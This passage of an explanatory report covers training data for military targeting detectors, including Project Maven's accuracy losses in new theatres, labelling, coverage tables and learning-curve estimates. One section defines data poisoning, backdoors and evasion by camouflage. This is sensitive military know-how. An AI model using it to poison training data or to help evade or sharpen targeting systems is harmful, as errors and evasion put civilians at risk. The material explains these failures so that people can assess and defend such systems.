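# Training data for battlefield targeting algorithms: how much is needed, how accurate it must be, and how it is protected from tampering

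## What a targeting model learns from its data

Armed forces use machine learning to search drone video, satellite pictures and radar returns for things they might attack. A targeting model is a machine-learning model that finds, classifies or ranks possible military targets, whether a person or a weapon then acts on its output. To train a model to recognize tanks, engineers gather many example images, people mark the tanks in them, and an algorithm adjusts the model until its output matches the marks. These marked examples are the training data. Because the model learns what a tank looks like from these examples and not from rules written by engineers, an assessor deciding whether to trust it has to judge the training data as well as the software.

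Much of the public evidence comes from Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense set up in April 2017 to help analysts who could not keep up with drone video from the campaign against Islamic State. The founding memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), lists data labelling first among the team's tasks. The department's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* says the initial focus was 38 classes of object. By December 2017 the team had models running in Somalia, and Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, reports that it had first trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from that country. Google, an early partner, withdrew after its employees protested in 2018, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think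 tank CSIS, distinguishes Maven, the whole programme including the models that recognise objects, from Maven Smart System, the map-based software Palantir built to display the models' detections alongside many other feeds. News stories often confuse the two. Every US regional command now uses Maven Smart System, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

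### One image, from collection to retraining

Suppose a small drone films an infantry fighting vehicle parked half under trees beside a road. The vehicle is built to carry soldiers, but it has armour, tracks and a turret, so many people would call it a tank. One frame of the video goes into a dataset.

Armies have their own recordings, but outside researchers often use what they can find online. *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (2025) describes a benchmark of 18,421 frames from Telegram channels, X and YouTube. The researchers looked mainly for high-altitude drone videos with two or more vehicles in view. That rule suits a benchmark for tracking several vehicles at once, but it would be a poor way to choose training data for a model meant to find a lone vehicle under trees, because it filters out most such vehicles. People also tend to upload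 footage of a burning column rather than forty minutes of empty road, but a model needs the empty road too, or it will raise false alarms over it.

Engineers then remove corrupt files and repeated images, including near-duplicates such as consecutive frames of a parked vehicle. Near-duplicates can skew a model and make it worse at handling anything new, according to *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with other US agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. But discarding every blurred frame can also harm the model, because drone footage shot in a high wind will contain plenty of blur that the model was never trained on.

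A person labels the vehicle in an image by drawing a box around it and naming it. The label is meant to record the ground truth, which is what was really there. In the 1,700-image military drone dataset behind *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (2026), each image has a text file that holds the box coordinates and the class. The classes include "Tank" and "Vehicle", so the annotator has to choose which one fits an infantry fighting vehicle. The Telegram benchmark avoids this choice because its written definition of "Heavily Armored" covers tanks, infantry fighting vehicles, artillery and air defence systems. Two careful annotators could therefore give the same pixels different labels, each correct under its own dataset's rules, and an engineer who merged the datasets without reconciling the definitions would be training the model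 on contradictory labels.

Before training, engineers split the labelled images into a training set, a validation set for tuning, and a test set held back for the final measurement. The NSA wants no overlap between them, which is easy to violate by accident with video. If frame 200 of a clip goes into the training set and frame 201 into the test set, the model scores well on frame 201 because it was trained on a nearly identical image.

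In the field, the model runs on footage filmed in a different place and month from its training footage, perhaps with a different camera. Any such difference between training and use is called distribution shift. On Maven Smart System, an operator sees the model's output as a yellow box around the possible target.

The footage may then be reused as training data, and the labels that take the least work to get are the boxes that the model drew and an operator accepted. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026), a survey of how detectors perform in new settings, describes how noisy machine-made labels can bias the next version of the model, which then produces noisier labels. Missed objects are a worse problem, because a vehicle that the model missed has no box. Unless a person finds it, it enters the new training set as background, and the retrained model learns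 to keep missing it. NSA calls for fresh verification and validation each time new data or user feedback goes into a model, and for handling that data as securely as the original training set.

### How an object detector learns

The model in this example is an object detector: it draws a box around each object it finds in an image and names its class. Deshmukh and colleagues write the output for an image x as a set of triples,

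f(x) = {(b₁, c₁, s₁), …, (b_N, c_N, s_N)},

where b is a box, c a class and s a confidence score. The number of detections, N, can be zero.

The detector contains millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. At the start of training, its outputs are close to useless. The training algorithm runs the detector on the frame, compares the output with the label and computes a penalty, called the loss, with one part for a wrong class and another for a misplaced box. A common choice for the class part is the negative logarithm of the model's score for the labelled class. If the model gives "heavily armoured" a score of 0.30, the penalty is −ln 0.30, or about 1.20; at a score of 0.90, it would be about 0.11. The algorithm then calculates a small change to each weight that would reduce the penalty, makes those changes and moves on to the next image, repeating the process many thousands of times.

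This procedure moves the weights towards the annotator's label, such as "truck", just as strongly when the label is wrong. It can also reinforce any cue that lowers the penalty, including the background. If most of the armoured vehicles in the training set stand on churned mud and most of the lorries stand on tarmac, the model may come to rely on mud to identify armoured vehicles. It will then do well on a test set with the same pattern and badly on an armoured vehicle in a car park.

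### Counting right and wrong detections

Take a test area with 100 real vehicles. The detector finds 80 of them and also puts 40 boxes on things that are not vehicles. Recall, the share of real objects that it detects, is 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision, the share of its detections that are right, is 80 out of 120, or 67%. (Testers usually count a detection as right if the class matches and the box overlaps the labelled box by at least half, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area.)

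Precision and recall trade off against each other. The operator, or whoever configures the system, sets a minimum score, and the system hides any detection below it. With a higher minimum, the same detector might show 60 real vehicles and 10 false ones, which raises precision to 86% but lowers recall to 60%.

Precision also depends on how many real vehicles there are to find. Suppose the same detector is used in a quiet sector of the same size with only 10 vehicles. If it still finds 80% of them and makes 40 false detections, only 8 of its 48 boxes contain real vehicles, and its precision falls to 17%. A precision figure therefore means little without a description of the setting where it was measured. It also doesn't show what the false detections were. Precision would be the same whether the 40 false boxes were on boulders, which would waste an analyst's time, or on minibuses, which could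 endanger civilians.

*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's history of Maven, reports that more than half of the programme's early detections were wrong, a precision below 50%. During one live raid, though, the software detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen. The review gives no recall figure, so readers cannot tell from it how many people and vehicles the early models missed.

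### What the confidence score means

People tend to read the score as a probability, which is fair only if the model is calibrated. In a calibrated model, about 60% of detections with a score of 0.6 should be correct, to use the example in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025). That percentage applies to a large batch of detections, in conditions like those in which the engineers checked the model. A score of 0.9 on the vehicle under the trees does not mean a 90% chance that it is hostile, or that striking it would be lawful. Nor can the operator tell from the score whether the training set included anything resembling the scene.

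*Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) reports tests of a vision model built to predict safety, under changed conditions such as darkened or blurred images. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect, the model scored 0.944 in familiar conditions and 0.676 in the dark. Its confidence gave almost no sign of this decline. On the same scale, the best of three standard confidence measures scored 0.543 at separating changed inputs from familiar ones. The model was not a military detector, but the result does not appear specific to its task.

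Engineers can recalibrate a detector's confidence scores, but the benefit is limited. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews two studies of detectors for road scenes. In one, recalibration improved the scores on foggy images, but the fog still made the placement of boxes less accurate. In the other, most of a detector's errors on a new dataset were missed objects. Both teams had set their thresholds on data like the training data, so neither could guarantee a miss rate in the new conditions. An operator can use low confidence scores to identify doubtful detections, but not missed vehicles, which have no box and therefore no score.

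### Four requirements that can fail separately

A targeting model's training data must meet four requirements, and meeting three of them is no evidence that it meets the fourth. The data must be relevant to the place, sensor and enemy in question, there must be enough of it, and its labels must be accurate. It must also have integrity, meaning that its handlers can show where it came from and that nobody has altered it without authority.

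If a model is trained on 50,000 images of armoured vehicles, all taken in a desert in summer, and the buyer wants to use it in a northern forest in January, the data is wrong for the job, even if every label is correct and the chain of custody is complete. Maven has lost accuracy in snow, dense foliage and changeable desert, according to the monitoring group Airwars. A large number of civilian images is not enough either. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) starts from the concern that models trained on such images may do poorly on military vehicles.

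In the opposite case, the enemy fields a new air defence vehicle, and the army has 40 good images of it, taken on the relevant front, correctly labelled and securely stored. The army only needs more of them. Armies are often in this position because, as *Bytes and Battles* (2024), a study from the Canadian think tank CIGI, points out, military data is scarcer than civilian data, harder to obtain, and often scattered among services, allies and contractors who cannot or will not share it.

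A dataset can be inaccurate even if it is large, relevant and protected from tampering. Suppose a vague labelling guide led annotators to mark every canvas-covered farm lorry as a military truck. The dataset could still contain plenty of images from the right theatre, and checking a cryptographic hash (a short code computed from a file, which changes if the file does) could confirm that no one had altered the data since. The check would not reveal the labelling error, because the labels were already wrong when the hash was computed.

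Integrity is the hardest of the four to judge from the data alone. Suppose an insider alters 50 images out of 50,000. At least 99.9% of the labels are still correct, so the set is accurate by any ordinary measure. An inspector who checks 500 images at random has about a 61% chance of drawing none of the altered ones. A set can also lack integrity when nothing is wrong with its images but there is no record of their provenance, meaning where they came from, who handled them and what those people changed. The definition that NSA takes from the US intelligence community rests on whether people can trust the data because of its provenance.

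### Error, shift, poisoning and evasion

If the fielded model misses an infantry fighting vehicle like the one in the example, no box appears around it on the operator's screen. The miss could have at least four different causes.

A targeting model may miss a vehicle for several reasons. The cause is honest error if annotators left half-hidden vehicles unmarked because they did not notice them. It is distribution shift if the labels were fine but all the footage came from summer and it is now winter. It is data poisoning, which comes in several kinds, if somebody deliberately altered or added training data to make the model work incorrectly. It is evasion if the training data was clean and suited to the job but the vehicle's crew have fitted a covering that makes the finished model miss it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes poisoning, which happens while the model is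 in training, from evasion, which happens once it is in use.

Labelling error, distribution shift, poisoning and evasion are all often called "bad data" or "hacking the AI" in public discussion, but they need very different remedies. Relabelling corrects honest mistakes but doesn't make up for a lack of winter footage. Adding winter footage helps with distribution shift, but if an insider is altering files, they can alter the new footage too. Auditing the training set won't reveal evasion, because evasion doesn't change the training data.

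It is difficult to tell from the outside whether a problem is innocent or the result of an attack. CIGI notes that a wrong label looks the same in the file whether it was a mistake or an attack. NSA's rule of thumb is that gradual change in a model's performance suggests drift (its word for distribution shift), while abrupt and dramatic change suggests an attacker. That seems reasonable for a hospital or a bank, but it is less reliable in war. Innocent shift is often abrupt there, because a brigade can move from steppe to city in a day and snow can fall overnight. A competent poisoner, meanwhile, may want no visible change at all. A backdoor is a hidden fault, learned in training, that a particular pattern in the input triggers. Until that pattern appears, the model's measured performance can look normal.

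One of these problems can also lead to another. Using a wooden decoy to fool the model is evasion. If an annotator later labels the decoy "tank" in footage used for training, the label is an honest error, or poisoning if the enemy built the decoy to corrupt the training data.

### Recognising an object and choosing a target

An object detector identifies whether a vehicle of a given class is present, but the labels on vehicle images don't record who is inside. Shabibi describes a case in which the detection was apparently correct. In October 2019, during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi at Barisha in Syria, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. By Barakat's account, they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military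 rejected his claim of harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. A test of the object detector would count this event as a success because the model found a vehicle that was there.

Some systems go further and rate people or places as likely targets. Their training data is of another kind. An inspector can, at least in principle, walk up to a wreck and establish that it was a tank. "Combatant" is a judgement that some official made earlier, often on partial evidence, and a model trained on such judgements reproduces them along with their mistakes. CIGI gives the example of a vision model that classes people as combatants because they carry weapons. That may work in one region and fail in another where civilians carry them by custom. Every box in that dataset could be in the right place. (Maven Smart System also has a ranking function, but the one that CSIS describes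 ranks the aircraft and weapons available for a strike, once there is a target.)

Maven Smart System is a decision-support tool. People review its labels, and a user selects the target and orders the strike. In principle, human review can catch errors caused by bad data, such as the 40 false detections in the earlier example, but it can't restore the 20 vehicles that never got a box. How many errors people catch depends on their time and attention. One officer whom Kraus quotes from Manson's book described quickly agreeing with the software: "Accept. Accept. Accept." In *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, Manson cites an official who put US capacity, with Maven's help, at five thousand targets a day. That is one every 17 seconds around the clock, though many teams would share the work.

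A weapon that selects its own target has no such filter, so an error in the training data can directly affect the strike. In 2017 Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran Maven, said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". Manson has since reported that AI targeting software is in at least two secret systems, one in the air and one in the water, that could find, select and kill targets entirely on their own. The systems are meant for the defence of Taiwan.

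## Matching the data to the place, the sensor and the enemy

To judge whether a training set is relevant, an assessor first needs a written description of the conditions in which the army means to use the model. For the infantry fighting vehicle under the trees, the description would cover the types of vehicle to be found, the terrain and season, the sensor, and the sensor's height and viewing angle. It would also cover the state of the vehicle (intact, burnt out, missing its turret, or hidden under nets or branches) and anything civilians are likely to have nearby, such as tractors, minibuses and ambulances.

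Each entry has to be narrow enough that two people would sort the same image the same way. "Winter" is too broad because it covers fresh snow, thaw and bare brown mud, which look very different from the air. Image quality should have an entry too. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026), from the Dutch research institute TNO, lists conditions meant to produce varied captions for pictures of military vehicles, including motion blur, overexposure and compression artefacts as well as desert sand, snow, dust storms and maintenance areas.

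Some conditions are hard to foresee without being in the field. Maven's historian, Katrina Manson, told The Wire China that on a drone boat with only one camera, a single drop of sea spray can interrupt target tracking.

Civilian objects need particular care, because a list of classes does not specify which are targets. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes ZIR, a Ukrainian targeting kit for strike drones. The "target types" it can identify include civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks and artillery. A model needs examples of minivans to tell them from military vehicles, but the specification must also state what the system should do when it recognises one.

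### A coverage table

The next step is to count the dataset's images for each combination of conditions and record the counts in a coverage table. With 10 target types, 4 terrain or season settings, 3 sensors and 3 object states, the table has 360 cells, one for each combination. If 10,000 images were spread evenly, each cell would hold about 28.

Real collections are lopsided, because cameras record what is common and easy to film. Suppose the 10,000 images break down like this:

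| Condition | Share of images |
|---|---|
| Target type, commonest to rarest | 30%, 20%, 15%, 10%, 8%, 6%, 5%, 3%, 2%, 1% |
| Terrain or season | Summer fields 70%, woodland 15%, town 10%, snow 5% |
| Sensor | Daylight camera 80%, thermal camera 18%, satellite radar 2% |
| Object state | Intact and uncovered 85%, camouflaged 12%, damaged 3% |

If the conditions vary independently of one another, the expected number of images in a cell is the total number of images multiplied by the share for each condition. The most common vehicle, intact and filmed in summer fields by a daylight camera, should appear in 10,000 × 0.30 × 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.85, or 1,428 images. The same vehicle, camouflaged in snow and filmed by a thermal camera, should appear in about 3. Of the 360 cells, 140 have an expected count below one, while the ten cells for intact vehicles filmed in summer fields by a daylight camera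 should hold 4,760 images, nearly half the collection.

Independence is an optimistic assumption. If one unit supplied all the thermal video and flew only in July, there are no thermal images of snow, and 30 cells are empty. This gap would not show in the totals, because a supplier could still truthfully report 1,800 thermal images and 500 images of snow.

The table also leaves out viewing angle and whether civilians are nearby. Adding three angles and the presence or absence of civilians would bring it to 2,160 cells with fewer than five images each. Nobody fills a table that large, so the assessor has to cut it down, first by removing combinations that cannot occur in the theatre, then by ranking the rest by how often they will occur and how much harm an error would do.

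An easier check is whether every pair of conditions, such as "thermal with snow" or "damaged with town", appears somewhere in the data. The example has 133 such pairs, compared with 360 full combinations. This check would catch the July thermal video, but it is a weak test. With the independent shares in the table, every pair has an expected count of at least two images, but 140 of the full combinations have an expected count below one.

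For an important cell that is empty, the army can collect more images, try to fill the gap with synthetic data, or forbid the use of the model in those conditions. Forbidding use is acceptable as long as somebody enforces it. A cell with few images is not always a serious problem, since a detector can carry over some of what it learned from neighbouring cells. The army has to measure how much carries over, and separately calculate how many test images it needs for each condition.

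This counting requires a record of when, where and how each image was taken. Such records are often missing. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, assembled five public datasets of drone images. They could not find the flight height for one dataset or the camera model for another. The dataset with no camera model supplied 95% of the image pairs in their three training collections.

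If records are missing, an assessor with a few hundred recent images from the front can train a second, simple model to distinguish them from the training images, then test it on images held back from its own training. If the model does no better than chance, it has detected no difference between the two sets. If it is right 95% of the time, the sets differ, but the cause may be as harmless as a logo in the corner of the video, so someone still has to inspect the images.

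### What changes when the conditions change

Distribution shift means that training images x and their correct labels y come from one probability distribution, P_train(x, y), while images and labels in the field come from another, P_use(x, y).

Snow changes how a tank looks in an image but not its correct label. A change in the enemy's equipment, say from mostly tanks to mostly lorries, alters how often each class appears, which can change the model's precision even if every vehicle looks the same. The correct label can also change for images identical to those in the training set, for example if the enemy starts carrying ammunition in ordinary white vans or one side begins driving the other's captured tanks. Adding more images with the old labels would make this last problem worse.

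Several recent studies have measured how much worse detectors perform when conditions change. Most use mean average precision, or mAP, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall over all confidence thresholds and classes. The TNO studies below use a strict version that also averages over several degrees of overlap between the model's box and the labelled one.

Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, none of them camouflaged. It scored 86.6 on uncamouflaged test vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Foliage and netting lowered the score most, to 54.1 and 60.4, because they break up a vehicle's outline. Multi-spectral camouflage, which changes the surface but leaves the shape largely intact, lowered it only to 75.4, though on a smaller selection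 of vehicles.

Most of these were close-up photographs taken from the ground, in which a person could easily see the vehicle. The detector's main difficulty was telling similar types apart, such as a tank from a self-propelled howitzer. The result is therefore poor evidence of how often a drone at altitude would miss a camouflaged vehicle altogether, and that rate could be higher or lower.

The test set also has empty cells, because the researchers could find foliage and netting images for only 7 of the 15 vehicle types, and multi-spectral images for only 4. They could test 18 of the 45 combinations of vehicle and camouflage. Adding synthetic camouflage to the training images raised the overall score to 69.9, recovering less than half of the loss.

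Viewing height can matter as much as camouflage. Eker and colleagues, also at TNO, trained a vehicle detector on infrared drone images taken mostly from 80 to 120 metres. It scored 63.3 on test images from the same collections, 50.8 on an unfamiliar collection with a similar view, and 25.6 on images taken from 5 to 20 metres. All five collections used long-wave infrared sensors with the same native resolution, so all of them would have met a specification for "thermal drone imagery".

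The researchers then tried to find out what the detector lacked by adding ordinary colour images from the new settings, converted to grey. This raised both scores by about 8 points, although grey images carry no information about heat, so part of the problem was the size of the vehicles, the angle and the background rather than infrared itself. Real infrared images from the new settings did much better. About a thousand of them, from the low-flying collection, helped raise the score there from 25.6 to 52.3, and the detector got no worse on its original collections. But the added images and the test images came from the same collection, so an army would see a gain of that size only if it could film somewhere very like the place where it was going to fight.

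Detectors trained to find vehicles in aerial images of one place can perform worse in another. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, attribute this to differences in road networks, urban layouts and the local mix of vehicles, among other differences. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University, the US Army's research laboratory and Florida State University, used generated images to adapt detectors to new places, which improved precision by 4 to 23% over training on the original place alone.

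The best detector in familiar conditions may not be the best in unfamiliar ones, so a buyer may not be able to rely on just any decent test to choose between products. In *SULAND v2* (2026), a benchmark for spotting landmines on the surface from drones and ground robots, the ranking of the detectors changed when the researchers moved from familiar test images to images from unfamiliar conditions, and larger models were not consistently more robust.

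### The Air Force's missile detector

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target recognition model, reported in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The model's first data came from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from a different sensor, looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the model was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

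The model was 25% accurate in this test, but its confidence in its answers was 90%. People often misreport this as a fall in accuracy from 90% to 25%. Simpson found the high confidence more worrying than the low accuracy, and he blamed the people who had "fed it the wrong training data".

The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the account does not show which change caused the drop in accuracy. The angle is a plausible cause, because a missile on its launcher has a long profile and often a distinctive shadow when seen from the side, but is a narrow strip from above. Testers would have had to change one condition at a time to find the cause, for example by keeping the old sensor while moving to the new angle. Simpson also gave no number of images and did not define "accurate", so the 25% is best treated as an anecdote from an early system. However, it resembles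 what TNO measured in 2026 with a much newer detector and a change of height.

Defense One also explains that armies may have a great deal of overhead imagery but very little from other viewpoints, because nobody had a use for those viewpoints at the time. A company building driverless cars can send a car out to film more pedestrians, but it is harder to film Russian or Chinese missiles from the missing angles.

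### Maven in Afghanistan, the Philippines and Ukraine

In actual operations, Maven's models also lost accuracy when they were used in a new place. *The AI that transformed American warfare* (2026), The Economist's review of Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that models with success rates of 70% in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines. People had stood out against the dusty yellow ground in Afghanistan, but in the Philippines they walked in front of thick green jungle. Manson told The Wire China that the objects were different too, and that the models had "30 percent accuracy or lower" in the Philippines.

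The software reached 70% after work in Afghanistan, where in 2018 it had mistaken trees for people and rocks for buildings. The review does not define success, which makes the fall hard to interpret. If the figure is recall, the models went from missing three people in ten to missing seven, and if it is precision, the share of boxes that were false rose by the same amount. Manson says the Maven team struggled to measure accuracy, partly because it had no baseline for how well people did the same job.

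After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the models had to deal with snow and large numbers of Russian tanks, and they performed poorly with both. According to Manson, detection scores fell to between 10 and 30%. The models also could not identify tanks whose turrets had been blown off, so they could not be used to assess battle damage. An army needs to know which tanks it has already destroyed, partly so that it doesn't fire another missile at a wreck. A model can't learn the difference from pictures of intact tanks, so the training data must include images of damaged tanks and a written definition of "damaged".

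The Americans responded by gathering new satellite images of the column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv and sending them to the companies that supplied the algorithms, which retrained the models. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Manson describes retraining "overnight", but elsewhere she says that the recovery took time. Both can be true, since a training run may finish overnight even if its images and labels took weeks to assemble. By May, about three months into the invasion, the battle for Kyiv was over. According to Kraus, US forces had by then resolved early technical difficulties and were frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine.

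During 2021 and 2022 the programme also cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen, or fewer than 2%, for use in Ukraine. The Economist does not give the reason for each cut. Some of the discarded algorithms may have been old versions or designed to detect things of no interest there, so the figure isn't a failure rate. But having many models evidently did not guarantee that many would suit a European winter.

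Retraining did not fully solve the problem either. Long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it still made ten incorrect detections per square kilometre, according to the same review. At that rate, a sector 20 kilometres by 20 would have 4,000 false detections.

The United States has tried to gather data in advance for a possible war over Taiwan. In 2023 it began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels, and its models can now sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson reports that, despite an enormous amount of data, accuracy is still "not where anyone would want it to be".

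### Why a good match does not last

A dataset can match the battlefield when the army accepts it, then become a worse match each month. The weather causes some of this drift, and in war the enemy causes much of the rest. An enemy who knows that a detector is searching for his vehicles has a reason to change how they look.

The effect on a model's overall recall follows from simple arithmetic. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the shares of real vehicles in each condition, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the model's recall in each, then

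overall recall = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_k r_k.

Suppose a model finds 90% of uncovered vehicles and 40% of vehicles under nets, and at first the enemy uses no nets. Each month, crews put nets over a tenth of the vehicles that are still uncovered. After six months, 53% remain uncovered, and overall recall is 0.53 × 90% + 0.47 × 40%, or about 67%. The model has not changed, so it will still score 90% if the army reruns its old acceptance test.

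In mid-2026, the Russian army began painting trucks in black and white stripes, like the dazzle camouflage on First World War warships. Chapple reports in *Zebra Trucks* that the patterns could hide vehicles from Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas explained in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the painted trucks no longer resemble the images that engineers used to train the model. He expected any one pattern to have "a brief shelf life", because engineers could retrain the model on thousands of images of striped vehicles.

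A Ukrainian officer quoted by UNITED24 Media, a government-backed Ukrainian outlet, said the stripes would not stop his side from burning the trucks. He and Humphreys do not necessarily disagree, because a human pilot can easily see a striped truck, perhaps better than a plain one. The paint matters most when the model searches alone or when a person looks only at what the model has flagged.

The side that owns the trucks can adapt faster, though, because a crew can repaint a truck in an afternoon. If drones film 50 different striped trucks a day and the engineers want 2,000, they have to wait 40 days for the images alone, and by then there may be a new pattern. Retraining in a hurry is also risky because the enemy can stage what the drones film, so somebody has to check the new images before they go into the model.

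### How often Ukrainian engineers retrain

Ukraine probably has more experience of this race than any other country, but there is little public evidence of how fast it moves. CSIS, which interviewed Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, found that engineers "frequently retrain" their recognition models on new operational data to deal with decoys and camouflage, but it does not say exactly how often. Many companies build small models on small datasets, partly so that they can update them quickly and run them on cheap chips.

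The clearest figure comes from Zvook, a network of acoustic sensors that listens for drones and missiles. It needs about a week to gather enough recordings of a new type of drone to train its model, after which its engineers update all the sensors remotely. A week may be close to the best case, because a new engine sounds much the same all year, whereas a new vehicle has to be filmed in different light, against different backgrounds and from several angles.

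Ukraine's front-line drones and other unmanned systems produce more than 50,000 video streams a month, and new data goes into the training collection daily, according to Defence Ministry figures in UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?*. Daily data does not mean a new model every day, because engineers still have to label the images, train on them, test the result and load it onto drones that may be in the hands of hundreds of units. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* says that drones with machine learning still depend on people to modify and train the model for new or complex environments.

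Ukraine does appear to collect data with a range of conditions in mind. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* describes Brave1 Dataroom, a secure data service whose datasets span different target types, weather, times of day, and visual and thermal sensors. A second platform, Avengers Labs, has 5 million labelled frames from the battlefield. The ministry says this platform detects 70% of the enemy equipment that appears in video streams, a measure of recall, and had already announced the same figure in 2025. It has not broken the figure down by season, sensor or camouflage, so an outsider cannot tell whether the model held steady while the enemy adapted, improved in some conditions and worsened in others, or was not measured again.

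## Estimating how much data is enough

A coverage table shows where a dataset has few images, but not how many each cell needs. Published figures vary too widely to be much help on their own. TNO's camouflage researchers trained their detector on 360 photographs of 15 vehicle types. Training a single Maven algorithm might take 10,000 images, according to The Economist's review of Manson's book, and Maven as a whole has used millions.

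The amount of data needed depends first on how many errors the army will accept, since halving the error rate usually takes far more than twice as many images. It also grows with the number of classes, and grows faster if they look alike. Telling a tank from a self-propelled howitzer takes more examples than telling a tank from a bus. Each additional season, sensor or viewing angle the model must handle requires more images. A model already trained on millions of ordinary photographs needs fewer military images than one trained from scratch.

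Nagy, an engineer at the US Navy's weapons centre at China Lake, wrote in *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems* (2022) that buyers had no official guidance on how to judge the quantity or quality of training data. Nagy blamed problems with training data for a significant amount of repeated work, cost overruns and delays.

### The learning curve

The usual method is to train the same model several times on increasing amounts of data, test each version on the same held-back images, and fit a curve to the results:

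error(n) = a n^(−b) + c

Here n is the number of training images and error(n) is the error after training on them, such as the miss rate (100% minus recall). The term a sets the height of the curve, and the exponent b sets how fast the error falls. Each doubling of n multiplies the part of the error above c by 2^(−b), which is 0.71 if b is 0.5 and 0.81 if b is 0.3.

The term c is the error floor, which would remain however many more images of the same kind the army collected. It arises partly because some vehicles are completely hidden, some are too small for the sensor to resolve, and some test labels are wrong. The model may also be too small, or its training images may come from the wrong place. An army can lower c by fixing these problems.

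*Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models* (2025) applied this formula to satellite images, with training sets of 5,000 to 100,000. Each set contained all the images in the smaller ones, and the researchers kept the model and its settings the same. Without those controls, an engineer could mistake the effect of a better model or an easier batch of images for the effect of more data.

*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) links the slow decline of learning curves to rare situations. If a battlefield had 360 equally common situations and a model learned each one from a single example, the share it had not learned after n images would be e^(−n/360), or 6% after 1,000 images and 0.4% after 2,000. Real situations vary widely in frequency. If the probability of the kth most common one is proportional to k^(−(1+β)), the unlearned share instead falls as a power law with an exponent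 of β/(1+β). For β = 0.5 that is about 0.33, so doubling the data removes only about a fifth of the remaining error, because most of the new images show things the model could already recognise.

In an invented pilot project, a detector misses 30% of vehicles after training on 2,500 images and 24% after training on 5,000, and the army wants a miss rate of 10%. If the error floor c is 0, doubling the data multiplied the error by 0.8, so b is 0.322. The error has to fall by a further factor of 2.4, which requires 5,000 × 2.4^(1/0.322), or about 76,000 images in total. If c is 8%, the error above the floor fell from 22 points to 16 and has to fall to 2, which requires about 460,000 images.

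| Assumed floor c | Exponent b | Predicted miss rate at 10,000 images | Images needed for a 10% miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 19.2% | 76,000 |
| 5% | 0.40 | 19.4% | 146,000 |
| 8% | 0.46 | 19.6% | 460,000 |
| 10% | 0.51 | 19.8% | No amount is enough |

All four curves pass exactly through both pilot results, because two measurements cannot determine three unknowns. Doubling the data again to 10,000 images would barely help distinguish the curves, since their predictions at that size lie within 0.6 points of one another and, with 500 vehicles in the test set, chance often moves a measured miss rate by nearly 2 points. At 40,000 images, the gap between the top and bottom rows would be about 2.5 points, which a large test set could detect. By then, the army would have collected eight times as many images as in its original pilot to find out whether its goal was reachable.

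Even if the engineers knew that c was 0, small errors in the pilot would greatly change the estimate. It would have been 163,000 images if the second miss rate had been 25% instead of 24%, and 44,000 if it had been 23%.

Training a model on the test data itself gives a rough estimate of the lowest error it could reach. *Towards Foundational Models for Single-Chip Radar* (2025) did this with a small model, then extended its learning curve down to that error. It concluded that the trend could continue until the dataset, which already held about a million samples, was at most about 100 times larger. A second method, based on how image models behave, suggested that 10 to 1,000 times the current data was needed to delay overfitting, the point at which a model memorises its examples and stops improving on new ones.

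### How well small pilots predict the need

*How Much More Data Do I Need?* (Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) tested such estimates on large public datasets. The team, mostly at the chipmaker Nvidia, fitted four different curves to part of each dataset and compared the predictions with the accuracy measured as more data was added. On ImageNet, a collection of ordinary photographs, the model needed 900,000 images to reach 67% accuracy. Curves fitted to 600,000 images predicted the accuracy to within 1 to 6 points but misjudged the number of images needed by 120,000 to 310,000. Accuracy rises so slowly at that stage that a small error in predicting it becomes a large error in the number of images. One curve fitted to only 125,000 images gave an estimate of 4.5 million.

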